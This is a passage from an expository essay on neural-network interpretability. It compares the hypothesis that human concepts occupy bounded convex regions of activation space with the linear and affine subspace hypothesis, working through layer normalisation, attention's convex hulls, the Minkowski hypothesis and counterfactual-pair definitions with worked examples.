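# Convex Regions or Linear Subspaces: The Shape of Human-Interpretable Concepts in Neural Representations

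## Concepts, activations and the shapes at issue

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training sets the weights so that the function turns inputs, such as sentences or pictures, into useful outputs. The network computes intermediate results along the way, each of them a list of numbers. Interpretability researchers look for human concepts in these lists. For example, they ask how a network represents the fact that a picture shows something red or that a sentence is about an animal. Each list also gives the coordinates of a point in space, so researchers can ask what shape the points belonging to a concept form.

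Researchers have proposed two main hypotheses about the shape of concepts. In cognitive science, Peter Gärdenfors proposed in his theory of conceptual spaces that natural concepts form convex regions, and *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) extends this hypothesis to neural networks. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions or flat subspaces. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025.

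### From an input to a point

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes for an input at a given layer. Most current language models are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one activation per token, with the same number of entries, d, at every layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, describe a layer that amounts to

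h_new = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)),

where the attention module Attn brings in information from other tokens and the multi-layer perceptron MLP transforms each token's vector by itself. Each module adds its result to the running total. The activation of a token is therefore a point in d-dimensional space, with d often in the thousands, and every layer moves that point a little.

Running a thousand sentences through a network and recording the activation at one layer and one token for each gives a cloud of a thousand points. In *MAXBENCH*, a benchmark for concepts that take many values, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) record activations at the tokens just before a word that belongs to the concept, so the cloud for animals comes from the tokens just before an animal is mentioned. A claim about a concept's shape covers more than this cloud, including where new examples would fall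 and what the network would do with activations that no example has produced. Barez and colleagues call such a shape a feature if it predicts whether the concept is present and if changing it changes the network's behaviour to match. An outline drawn around the examples of red might predict whether red is present, but it doesn't show how to change the network's behaviour.

### What later layers take from a point

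Later layers work on an activation h mostly through weighted sums. A weighted sum multiplies each entry of h by a fixed weight, then adds the products and a constant: w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d + b, or w·h + b. Attention modules apply weight matrices, which are stacks of such sums. The MLP applies one matrix, passes each result through a simple nonlinear function (in the original transformer, one that replaces negative numbers with zero) and then applies a second matrix. The network's last step also uses weighted sums. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the probability of a next token y as proportional to exp(λ·γ_y), where λ is the final activation and γ_y is a vector the model has learned for that token.

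The weighted sum w·h depends only on how far h lies along the direction of w. Points that differ only in directions perpendicular to w give the same sum, however far apart they are. One weighted sum with a cut-off can therefore only divide the space in two. Enclosing a bounded region takes at least three such cuts in the plane, where they form a triangle, and at least d + 1 in d dimensions.

Before most of these sums comes layer normalisation. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, writes it, for an activation a with N entries, as

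LayerNorm(a) = g ⊙ (a − μ**1**) / √(σ² + ε) + b.

Here μ is the mean of the entries, σ² is their variance, **1** is the vector of ones, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and g and b are learned vectors, the gain and the bias. The small constant ε, 0.00001 by default, prevents division by zero. Riechers splits the formula into four steps. Subtracting the mean projects the point perpendicularly onto the hyperplane where the entries sum to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation, adjusted by ε, usually puts the point almost exactly √N from the origin. The gain then stretches the sphere of possible results into an ellipsoid, and the bias shifts the ellipsoid.

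Layer normalisation centres the vector (1, 2, 6) by subtracting its mean, 3, which gives (−2, −1, 3), then divides by the standard deviation, about 2.16, to give (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). The vector (10, 20, 60) gives the same result, apart from a minute effect of ε. *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (2020) states that layer normalisation is invariant to the scale of its input. Multiplying the input by −10 would flip the sign of all three numbers, so the operation discards the length of the centred vector but keeps its direction. Riechers notes that in the standard transformer, normalisation happens outside the running total. The attention module and the MLP receive a normalised copy, while the activation that passes to the next layer keeps its length.

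### Region, space and direction

A concept variable is a way in which inputs differ, such as colour or grammatical gender, and a concept value is one setting of that variable, such as red or feminine. "The concept" in a network may mean any of three objects, and mixing them up causes much confusion. The first is the region of a value, which is the set of points where its examples lie. The second is the space of a variable, made up of the dimensions along which a point moves when only that variable changes. The third is the direction for a pair of values, which leads from one to the other or distinguishes them.

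Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, trained a small network in which all three are easy to see. Its inputs were simple pictures of coloured shapes, labelled for colour, size, shape and position, and training tied each of these variables to its own coordinate. When the pictures covered all the colours of the rainbow, the network placed them along the colour coordinate in the order blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow, green. In this network, colour is a line, red is a stretch of that line (strictly, a bell curve with a centre and a width, because membership fades gradually), and the step from red towards yellow is a direction along it. Because the labels imposed the split into coordinates, the experiment is not evidence that an ordinary language model represents colour on a line. It does show that the same network can represent a value as a bounded region and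 its variable as a straight line.

The space of a variable may itself be bounded. Shaikh and colleagues also describe taste as a solid whose corners are sweet, bitter, salt and sour, with a smaller convex region inside it for sweet things. Whether a value such as sweet is bounded is therefore a separate question from whether its variable, taste, is bounded. Two people may both be right if one defends bounded regions with red in mind and the other defends subspaces with colour in mind.

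A direction can be either a displacement or a probe. A displacement is a vector v that is meant to change a concept's value when added to an activation. For gender in word vectors, Lee and colleagues write the vector for "queen" as roughly the vector for "king" plus a fixed difference v, and about the same v leads from "man" to "woman". A probe is a set of weights w that reads the value off an activation h through the sum w·h. Both are lists of d numbers, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that they transform differently. If an invertible matrix A re-describes the space, so that every activation h becomes Ah, then v becomes Av, whereas w has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings.

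The features "cat" and "happy", an illustration from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), show the difference. Suppose that in two dimensions each unit of "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and each unit of "happy" adds (1, 1). Two units of "cat" and three of "happy" then give (5, 3). The weights (1, −1) recover the amount of "cat", since 5 − 3 = 2. Using the "cat" displacement (1, 0) as a probe gives 5, because the first coordinate also includes the three units of "happy".

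A variable with two values needs only one displacement, but with K values, the differences between their average activations can span up to K − 1 dimensions. One method that Appapogu and colleagues compare builds a variable's space by taking the differences between all pairs of averages, keeping the leading dimensions, and placing the resulting flat space through the mean of the activations, which may be far from the origin.

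### The shapes

Picture an endless sheet of paper with one dot marked on it, the origin, where all coordinates are zero.

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. That is, if x and y are in the set, so is θx + (1 − θ)y for every θ from 0 to 1. A filled oval on the sheet is convex, but a crescent is not, because the segment between its tips leaves it. A convex body is a convex set that includes its edge, has an interior, and is bounded, meaning that some circle encloses it. Filled discs and filled triangles are convex bodies wherever they lie on the sheet.

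A half-space consists of all points x with a·x ≤ c, for a fixed non-zero vector a and a fixed number c. On the sheet, it is everything on one side of a straight line, including the line itself. A weighted sum with a cut-off defines a half-space. *Convex Sets*, a textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, connects half-spaces to the other shapes through the theorem that if two convex sets do not meet, some flat boundary has one on each side. We would therefore expect a probe to tell red from blue without error if both were compact blobs, so its success cannot by itself show that either is a subspace.

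A convex cone is a convex set that contains every positive multiple of each of its points. In two dimensions it looks like a wedge with its tip at the origin and sides that extend forever, and the narrowest is a single ray from the origin. The final activations that make a given token the most probable form a convex cone, because the boundary between that token and any other token is flat and passes through the origin.

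A linear subspace contains the sum of any two of its points and every multiple of each, including negative multiples and zero. On the sheet, the nontrivial examples are the straight lines through the origin. An affine subspace is a shifted linear subspace. Its points have the form Lq + s, where the columns of the matrix L give the directions, q is any list of k numbers, and s is the offset. Any straight line on the sheet is an affine subspace, whether or not it passes through the origin. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe define affine sets by the same formula as convex ones, θx + (1 − θ)y, but let θ be any real number, so an affine set contains the full line through any two of its points, not just the segment between them.

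The word "direction" can refer to more than one of these shapes. It means a ray, which is a cone, if only positive amounts of a concept make sense, and a whole line, which is a linear subspace, if negative amounts make sense too.

### Where the two views part

Every subspace is convex. As eCampusOntario points out, a set that contains the entire line through any two of its points also contains the segment between them. A finding that some concept occupies a convex set therefore favours neither view. The views differ on whether the shape has an outer limit and how it lies relative to the origin. A set is closed under an operation if applying the operation to points in the set always gives a point in the set. Single points aside, the shapes differ in closure as follows.

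| Shape | Bounded? | Contains the origin? | Closed under positive scaling? | Closed under sign reversal? | Closed under addition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex body | Yes | Depends on its position | No | Only if symmetric about the origin | No |
| Half-space a·x ≤ c | No | Only if c ≥ 0 | Only if c = 0 | No | Only if c ≤ 0 |
| Convex cone | No | Yes, if it includes its tip | Yes | Only if it is a linear subspace | Yes |
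| Linear subspace | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affine subspace that misses the origin | No | No | No | No | No |

Most of the entries have short proofs. A convex body is not closed under positive scaling because a large enough multiple of any point other than the origin lands outside the enclosing circle. A cone is closed under addition because convexity puts the midpoint of x and y in the set, and doubling the midpoint gives x + y. A cone that is also closed under sign reversal is a linear subspace, so the two shapes differ only in whether the negative of each point in the concept also belongs to it.

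The last row describes an affine subspace that misses the origin. It is not closed under sign reversal, because if it contained both x and −x, it would also contain their midpoint, which is the origin. Similar reasoning rules out closure under scaling and addition. Like a linear subspace, it extends without limit, but rescaling can move its points outside it, as it can with a ball. An argument that a concept's shape must survive rescaling would count against both this subspace and the ball, while an argument that the shape has no edge would count against only the ball.

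The outline of a cloud of examples cannot settle whether a concept is a bounded convex region or an affine subspace, because both shapes can be drawn around the same data. Any thousand points fit inside some ball, and in a 4,000-dimensional space they also lie in an affine subspace of at most 999 dimensions. Appapogu and colleagues encounter this problem when they sample points from an affine subspace fitted to a cloud. The subspace is unbounded, so they have to tune the spread of the samples to stay within the range of activations the model ordinarily produces. To learn whether the concept continues past that range, an experimenter has to set activations outside it and observe how the network responds.

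## The case for bounded convex regions

### Similarity as distance

The idea that concepts are regions comes from research on how people judge similarity. People find orange closer to yellow than to blue, and walnuts closer in taste to hazelnuts than to popcorn. Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, treats such judgements as distances between points, with things that seem more alike lying closer together. Each point's coordinates are its positions along quality dimensions such as temperature, weight, brightness and pitch. He thinks that people are born with some of these dimensions and learn others. For example, small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the container, and they begin to represent the two separately only at about age five.

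Dimensions that belong together form a domain. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (Tull, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sound, which has the dimensions of pitch and volume. A domain is roughly a concept variable, and what Gärdenfors calls a property is a concept value, typically the meaning of an adjective such as "red" or "sweet". He proposes that natural properties are convex regions of a domain. *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (Hernández Conde) calls this rule Criterion P. Gärdenfors reserves "concept" for bundles of properties, such as the colour, shape and taste of an apple.

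If red is a convex region, every shade between two red shades is also red. But the meaning of "between" depends on the coordinates, and Gärdenfors notes elsewhere that colour words and prepositions require polar convexity, which uses angles and distances from a centre. For example, the part of a ring with angles from 0° to 90° and distances from 1 to 2 is convex in polar coordinates, but the straight segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) leaves the region, passing through (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 from the centre. Colour, the theory's standard example, may therefore not be convex in the straight-line sense that applies to activations.

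Tull and colleagues report that Gärdenfors supports convexity with experiments on how people divide up colour space and with the argument that convex concepts are easier to learn. A learner who assumes that properties are convex can extend the word "red" from a few examples to all the shades between them. Without that assumption, the learner could infer nothing about the shade halfway between two examples of red.

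Both grounds support convexity, but neither implies that the regions are bounded. Gärdenfors represents weight as a half-line starting at zero. If "heavy" means anything above some weight, it is a convex region of that line with no upper bound. The formal definition that Tull and colleagues give also allows unbounded regions, since it requires only convexity and a technical condition that allows probabilities to be assigned.

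They also define fuzzy concepts, in which membership C(z) runs from 0 to 1 and satisfies

C(pz + (1 − p)z′) ≥ C(z)^p · C(z′)^(1−p)

for any points z and z′ and any p between 0 and 1. In words, membership at a point between z and z′ is at least a weighted geometric average of the memberships at the two ends. A bell curve satisfies this, and the points where it exceeds a fixed positive level form a bounded region. But so does the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−w·z)), which turns the weighted sum of a linear probe into a probability and keeps rising without limit in the direction of w. A linear probe therefore counts as a fuzzy concept under this definition, and whoever wants bounded regions has to find the bound somewhere else.

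### Nearest prototypes

Concepts may form convex regions because people sort things by typical examples. *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds* (Warglien and Gärdenfors, 2011) links convex regions to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory, in which some members of a category are more typical than others. Suppose each colour word has a prototype, its most typical shade, and people give every other shade the name of the nearest prototype. The shades then fall into cells, one per prototype, forming a Voronoi tessellation.

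These cells are always convex if distance is the ordinary Euclidean kind. A point x is at least as close to prototype p as to prototype q when

‖x − p‖² ≤ ‖x − q‖².

Multiplying out gives ‖x‖² − 2p·x + ‖p‖² on the left and the same expression with q on the right. The term ‖x‖² cancels, which leaves

2(q − p)·x ≤ ‖q‖² − ‖p‖².

This is a half-space. The cell of p consists of the points that satisfy one such inequality for every rival prototype, so it is an intersection of half-spaces. Any intersection of convex sets is convex, because a segment between two points that lie in all the sets lies in each of them. (City-block distance, which adds up the differences along each coordinate, lacks the cancellation, and its cells need not be convex.)

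The derivation also shows which cells are bounded. If three prototypes lie on a line at 0, 4 and 10, the cell of 4 runs from 2 to 7, but the cell of 0 contains everything below 2 and the cell of 10 everything above 7. A point at 1,000 belongs to the cell of 10, even though it is far from 10. A cell is bounded only if other prototypes surround its own on all sides. Enclosing a region in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 half-spaces, one from each other prototype, so a bounded cell requires at least d + 2 prototypes in total. An activation space of 4,000 dimensions would need at least 4,002, so a dozen colour words would leave every cell unbounded.

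Warglien and Gärdenfors nevertheless describe the cells as compact, which for sets of this kind means closed and bounded. They are right if the whole space is bounded. The tetrahedron that represents taste is an example, since its faces bound the outer cells. In such cases the boundedness comes from the domain, not from sorting by prototype.

### Communication and fixed points

Warglien and Gärdenfors also give an argument that directly uses the bound. They hold that meanings emerge when people communicate until their minds "meet". For example, a child points at something, an adult looks, the child checks where the adult is looking, and both adjust until neither has a reason to change. Mathematically, this meeting is a fixed point of some map f, a point x where f(x) = x.

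To see how the argument works, let s be what a speaker means and h what a hearer understands, each a point in that person's own conceptual space. A round of conversation turns the pair (s, h) into a new pair f(s, h). The minds have met if another round leaves the pair as it is. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a pair exists under four conditions:

- The set of possible pairs is closed and bounded. This holds if each person's set of possible meanings is closed and bounded.
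- The set of pairs is convex, which again follows if each person's set is convex.
- The map f is continuous. Warglien and Gärdenfors justify this by assuming that language preserves nearness, so that similar meanings lead to similar interpretations.
- The map sends the set into itself, so that a conversation never takes either person outside the set of possible meanings.

Much of the argument's appeal is that the two people don't need to have the same conceptual space. Words are discrete, but Warglien and Gärdenfors argue that a finite vocabulary can approximate a continuous map, because finitely many points can approximate a compact space as closely as one likes.

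In one dimension, the theorem has a short proof. If f sends the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, then f(x) − x is at least zero at x = 0 and at most zero at x = 1. Since f is continuous, f(x) − x must equal zero at some point, which is a fixed point of f. The theorem needs each of its conditions. The map x + 1 has no fixed point on the whole line, which is unbounded. A quarter turn has none on a ring, which is not convex. Doubling sends the interval from 1 to 2 onto the interval from 2 to 4, and its only fixed point, zero, lies in neither. The argument from scaling depends on whether the maps inside a network send a concept's region into itself.

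Boundedness is a premise of the argument, so the theorem is not evidence that concepts are bounded. Warglien and Gärdenfors conjecture that concepts have their shapes because those shapes make communication and memory efficient, just as wheels are round because round wheels make transport efficient. But maps on unbounded regions can have fixed points too. The map x/2 + 3 on the whole real line has one at 6, because each application halves the distance to 6. The existence of a fixed point also doesn't guarantee that a conversation will reach it. The map 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1 has a fixed point at 0.5, but applying it repeatedly from 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

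The argument is weaker still for neural networks. A transformer passes each token's activation forward through its layers once, without two parties adjusting to each other, so something else would have to favour bounded regions.

### What attention heads can produce

The attention module is a better candidate, because part of its computation is a weighted average. The module contains several heads that work in parallel. When a head updates a token, it computes a score s_j and a value vector v_j for every token j that it can draw on. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function and adds up the weighted values:

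α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k),  y = Σ_j α_j v_j.

Exponentials are positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1, so the output y is a weighted average of the value vectors. The set of all such averages is the vectors' convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them, so y lies in this hull whatever the scores are. The hull is a segment for two vectors and a filled triangle for three that don't lie on one line.

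The module then multiplies each head's output by a matrix W_h and adds the results. Matrix multiplication is linear, so W_h(Σ_j α_j v_j) = Σ_j α_j (W_h v_j), and each head contributes a point from the hull of its transformed values. The Minkowski sum A ⊕ B of two sets A and B is the set of all points a + b with a in A and b in B. The module's output lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' hulls.

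Suppose the first head has three transformed values, (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2), and the second has two, (1, 1) and (1, 3). The first hull is a triangle and the second is a vertical segment. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the first head produces (1, 0.5). With equal weights, the second produces (1, 2), and the module adds the two to get (2, 2.5). Sliding the triangle along the segment covers everything the module could produce for this input, which is a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (5, 1), (5, 3) and (1, 5). The point (6, 1) lies outside this region, so no choice of scores can produce it.

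Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, prove these results and add that the outputs fill the whole Minkowski sum, apart from corners and edges that softmax can only approach, if each head can produce any pattern of attention weights. This condition is hard to meet because a head computes its scores from a query vector that often has only 64 entries, while an image or a text may have hundreds of tokens. But the outputs stay inside the region even when the condition fails, and that is enough to bound them.

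### From DINOv2 to the Minkowski hypothesis

Fel and colleagues got these results by studying DINOv2, a transformer that learned to represent images without human labels. The version they examined divides an image into a grid of 256 patches and computes 261 tokens, one for each patch plus five others. Each activation has 768 entries.

They began with the linear view in a strict form, which holds that an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large, nearly perpendicular set. To find the directions, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation a as

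a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c.

The vectors d_i form a dictionary shared by all activations, and each coefficient z_i is the amount of d_i in a given activation. The dictionary had 32,000 vectors, about eight of which were used for any one token, and the coefficients could not be negative. The dictionary accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the activations. Many of its vectors had a recognisable meaning, such as the edges of objects or the shadows that indicate depth.

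However, several observations did not fit the strict picture. Three of the dictionary's vectors were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. The vectors also overlapped more than random ones would, and some formed tight clusters. Others came in nearly opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. The vectors most useful for a given task, such as estimating depth, lay close to a low-dimensional space. The activations within a single image varied smoothly over a low-dimensional set, even after Fel and colleagues removed the directions that encode position.

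These observations are evidence against the idea that concepts are sparse and nearly perpendicular, but much weaker evidence against subspaces. Two opposite vectors lie on a single line through the origin, which is a linear subspace, and a set of task vectors that needs few dimensions nearly lies in one. Some of the overlap may also come from the method. A longer version of the paper, Fel, Wang and colleagues' *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), points out that activations vary more in some directions than in others, and that an autoencoder trained to reduce squared error will place more of its vectors in the directions with more variation.

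The smooth variation within images suggested to Fel and colleagues that activations are mixtures of landmarks. DINOv2's training makes this plausible, because it rewards the network for matching images and patches to two large sets of prototypes, with 128,000 in each. They therefore proposed the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It starts from a large set of landmarks, called archetypes, and divides them into groups, called tiles. The archetypes of each tile span a convex polytope, which is a solid with flat sides. The hypothesis then has three parts:

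1. The set of a layer's activations is the Minkowski sum of these polytopes.
2. Each activation uses only a few tiles, and from each of them it takes a weighted average of the archetypes.
3. Archetypes that are active together form blocks that match the tiles.

(The longer version includes only the first two in the definition.) The activation for a patch of a rabbit might combine a point near the rabbit archetype in a tile of animals with a point from a tile of positions and one from a tile of depths.

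Under the Minkowski hypothesis, as in a sparse autoencoder, an activation is written as a sum of vectors with non-negative coefficients, but the coefficients within an active tile must sum to 1. In the autoencoder's formula, doubling the "rabbit" coefficient can make an activation twice as "rabbit", whereas the sum-to-1 constraint means an activation can go no further than the rabbit archetype. Fel and colleagues infer that steering towards a concept should have a maximum, beyond which further steering moves the activation away from anything the network normally produces.

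They present the hypothesis as a neural-network version of Gärdenfors's theory, but the two differ on where the typical example lies. Warglien and Gärdenfors place the prototype at the centre of its region, with less typical cases around it. An archetype is a corner, and every mixture lies to one side of it. The taste tetrahedron is closer to the archetype picture because pure sweetness is one of its corners.

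The proof about attention also does not fully establish the hypothesis, which posits one fixed set of archetypes for a layer. In the proof, the corners of the convex region are the current image's value vectors, so they differ from image to image. Each image therefore has its own convex region, and the union of these regions need not be convex. Linking the proof to the hypothesis requires evidence that the value vectors of different images repeatedly fall near the same archetypes.

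### The evidence from DINOv2

Fel and colleagues tested each part of the hypothesis on activations from the last layer. To test whether the activations form a Minkowski sum, they compared straight lines between tokens with paths through a series of neighbouring tokens. The straight lines soon left the region where activations occur, while the paths stayed close to it. Fel and colleagues take this as support, because a path could run along the faces of the polytopes.

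I would read the result the other way, since a Minkowski sum of convex sets is itself convex.

If a + b and a′ + b′ are two points in a Minkowski sum of convex tiles, their midpoint is the midpoint of a and a′ plus the midpoint of b and b′, so it is also in the sum. Straight lines between activations should therefore stay inside the set. The hypothesis can still hold if activations fill only part of the Minkowski sum, perhaps because each uses only a few tiles, but then its first part is too strong as stated. The success of the paths adds little evidence for the hypothesis, because a path that steps from token to token stays near the data whatever shape the data have.

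Fel and colleagues used archetypal analysis to test whether activations are weighted averages of landmarks. This method finds a few archetypes, which are weighted averages of real activations, and reconstructs every activation as a weighted average of those archetypes. With about ten archetypes per image, it matched or beat the sparse autoencoder. The comparison is uneven because the archetypes can be fitted to a single image, while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images. The result also can't distinguish a polytope from a flat space, because ten points span at most nine dimensions, and the best-fitting nine-dimensional affine subspace always reconstructs the activations at least as accurately as the ten archetypes do. The result is good evidence that an image's activations need few dimensions, which is consistent with both views.

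For the third part, they checked which archetypes were active together and found clear blocks after sorting the archetypes into clusters. The sparse autoencoder's coefficients had shown no such blocks. The archetype blocks fit the idea of tiles, but they do not show that each block corresponds to an attention head or a human concept.

Fel and colleagues call the hypothesis "a working hypothesis, not a proved theory of representation". They describe their evidence as observational and specific to one model, and decline to claim that it contradicts the linear representation hypothesis. They propose testing whether the blocks line up with individual heads and whether the contributions of different heads add up as the hypothesis predicts.

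Such tests need data from inside the attention module, because even a perfect map of the final activations would not determine which polytopes (the tiles) produced them. For example, a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 high is the Minkowski sum of a horizontal segment of length 4 and a vertical segment of length 2, and also of that vertical segment and two horizontal segments of lengths 1 and 3.

### What remains of the bound

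The proofs by Fel and colleagues cover only the output of the attention module, which the layer then adds to the old activation h (the residual connection). In the example with two heads, an old activation of (100, 0) shifts the four-sided region so that its corners are at (101, 1), (105, 1), (105, 3) and (101, 5). For a fixed h, the region keeps its size and shape. Attention can move each activation only a limited distance, but h differs from input to input, so the new activations can spread as widely as the old ones, or wider.

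A second problem is that softmax limits the weights but not the value vectors. If all the value vectors in the example double, the corners of the region move to (2, 2), (10, 2), (10, 6) and (2, 10). Every input still has a bounded region, but if value vectors can grow without limit, no single ball contains the regions of all inputs.

In a standard transformer, layer normalisation prevents this. The attention module computes its values from a normalised copy of the activation, whose length is bounded, so with fixed weights the values are bounded too. The same holds for the output of the MLP. If each module can add a vector of length at most r, then after L layers an activation is at most 2Lr longer than at the start. All the activations the network can produce from a bounded set of starting vectors therefore lie in some ball, possibly a very large one.

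However, normalisation weakens the case for convexity. Fel and colleagues show that affine maps, which combine a matrix multiplication with a shift, preserve weighted averages, but they acknowledge that layer normalisation is not affine. Layer normalisation places nearly all vectors on the surface of an ellipsoid, and the midpoint of two points on that surface lies inside the ellipsoid.

The ball also doesn't show that individual concepts are bounded. It contains the activations for every concept, and it would exist even if red were a straight line through the origin that the network used only up to a certain length. The bounded view requires red to have its own boundary, well inside the ball, beyond which the network stops treating an activation as red.

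## The case for linear and affine subspaces

According to the linear representation hypothesis, when a concept changes, the activation changes in a fixed direction. The hypothesis does not specify a boundary for the concept. Lee and colleagues credit Elhage and colleagues with popularising it in 2022.

In the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, every feature a network uses is a direction. One counterexample refutes this version, and Lee and colleagues list several, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because showing that one feature is not a direction doesn't rule out that others are. Most research relies on the weak version, so the hypothesis has to be judged separately for each concept and model.

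Some apparent failures of linear probes come from choosing the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe linear probes that Nanda and colleagues trained on a model of the board game Othello. The probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When they instead classified stones as "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move, accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99%.

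### Directions from counterfactual pairs

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three things that people had meant by "linear representation". The first is that differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" lie along a common line. The second is that a linear probe can measure a concept, and the third is that adding a vector can change a concept without changing others. The paper gives definitions that connect all three.

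Take a concept variable with two values in a fixed order, such as male⇒female. A counterfactual pair consists of two output tokens that differ only in this variable, Y(0) = "king" and Y(1) = "queen" for instance. Let γ(y) be the vector that the model has learned for token y. A vector v represents the concept if every such pair satisfies

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) ∈ Cone(v), where Cone(v) = {αv : α > 0}.

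The differences may have any length, but they must all point the same way as v.

Suppose that "king" is (2, 1), "queen" is (2, 3), "man" is (0, 1) and "woman" is (0, 2). The differences are (0, 2) and (0, 1), both positive multiples of v = (0, 1). Since the probability of a token y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the final activation, the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is

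λ·γ("queen") − λ·γ("king") = 2λ·v.

For λ = (1, 0.5) this equals 1, so if the model produces one of these two words, it produces "queen" with a probability of about 0.73. For "woman" against "man" the value is 0.5, and the probability of "woman" is about 0.62. The strength differs between pairs, but the same v works as a probe for both.

For interventions, Park and colleagues define a second vector from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding c times this vector to λ makes "queen" more probable relative to "king" as c grows, but leaves the odds of "king" against its French equivalent "roi" unchanged. This is because language and gender can each vary without changing the other. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable.

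The theorem holds for every real number c, so at the final read-out, moving further in the "more female" direction never stops favouring "queen" over "king". But the theorem compares only the two words in a pair, so some third word may become more probable than either if c is large enough.

Requiring the differences to lie on a ray is stricter than requiring them to lie on a line, because their signs must match too. But it is a weaker claim about the concept's shape than a subspace, because the definition restricts only the differences between vectors, not the vectors themselves. For example, if the vectors of all masculine words fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and each feminine partner is offset by exactly (0, 3), the feminine words fill a second disc. Every difference lies on one ray, but the masculine and feminine words each occupy a bounded convex region. This version of the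 hypothesis is therefore compatible with Gärdenfors's proposal for values such as red.

Park and colleagues tested their definitions on LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In a poster, Park, Choe and Veitch report that differences within counterfactual pairs are more parallel to the concept's direction than differences within random pairs. Lee and colleagues report that relations such as gender, translation, plurality and country–capital had a direction, but part–whole did not. The results support shared directions, although being more parallel than random pairs is a much weaker property than the exact alignment in the definition.

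Park and colleagues also report that causally separable concepts are perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence. Ordinary angles between the vectors mean little, because an invertible linear map can change them without changing any of the model's probabilities. Park and colleagues therefore measure angles with the inner product uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors. Under the right inner product, the probe for a concept and the vector that changes it coincide. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. But random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and Lee and colleagues cite work showing that this kind of rescaling can make vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts are not causally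 separable. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the reported orthogonality occurs practically everywhere, including where it should not.

The method also has a narrow scope. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no matching pair of tokens, and that a single pair may fit several concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. But Lee and colleagues note that all these proofs apply only to the last layer, where the read-out has the form exp(λ·γ(y)).

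### A concept value as an affine subspace

Park and colleagues describe how an activation moves when a concept changes. One can also ask where it may move while the concept stays fixed, and Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, build their definition on that. They represent each input by a vector Z and define a concept as a matrix A, whose k rows are weighted sums. An input has the concept at the value b if

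AZ = b.

Each independent equation removes one dimension, so in a d-dimensional space the solutions form an affine subspace of dimension d − k.

In three dimensions, let z₁ + z₂ measure how red an object is and let z₃ measure its size. The points with redness 4 form a plane, which contains (4, 0, 7), (1, 3, 1) and (1000, −996, 1). If we also require size 1, the plane shrinks to the line of points (t, 4 − t, 1) for real t, which contains the last two of these points. A third independent linear condition would leave a single point.

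The line does not pass through the origin, and doubling the point (1, 3, 1) gives (2, 6, 2), which is off the line and has redness 8 and size 2. In general A(2Z) = 2b, so rescaling an activation changes the values of its concepts but keeps it within the same family of parallel subspaces.

Most of these subspaces have almost as many dimensions as the full space. In 4,000 dimensions, fixing one reading leaves 3,999 dimensions free, and the set is unbounded because the concept doesn't constrain them. An everyday word such as "red" covers a range of readings. If that range is 3 to 5, the points form a slab between two parallel planes, bounded in redness and unbounded in the other directions. A property that is a bounded interval in Gärdenfors's colour domain can therefore be an unbounded set in the full activation space.

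Rajendran and colleagues also allow for noise. For a single reading a·z, they give the density of examples with value b as

p_b(z) ∝ p(z) · q(b − a·z),

where p is the density of all the data and q is a symmetric noise density. If the noise is small, examples cluster near the plane a·z = b, and they spread along it only as far as the data do.

Rajendran and colleagues assume linearity based on earlier experiments and prove that linear concepts are recoverable. Given sufficiently varied datasets, each filtered for a concept, any two models that fit the data agree on the concepts' readings, apart from order, scale and shifts. Under mild conditions, learning n one-dimensional concepts takes only n + 2 datasets. The result makes linear concepts more useful where they exist, but it doesn't explain why a network would form them.

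### Many concepts in one vector

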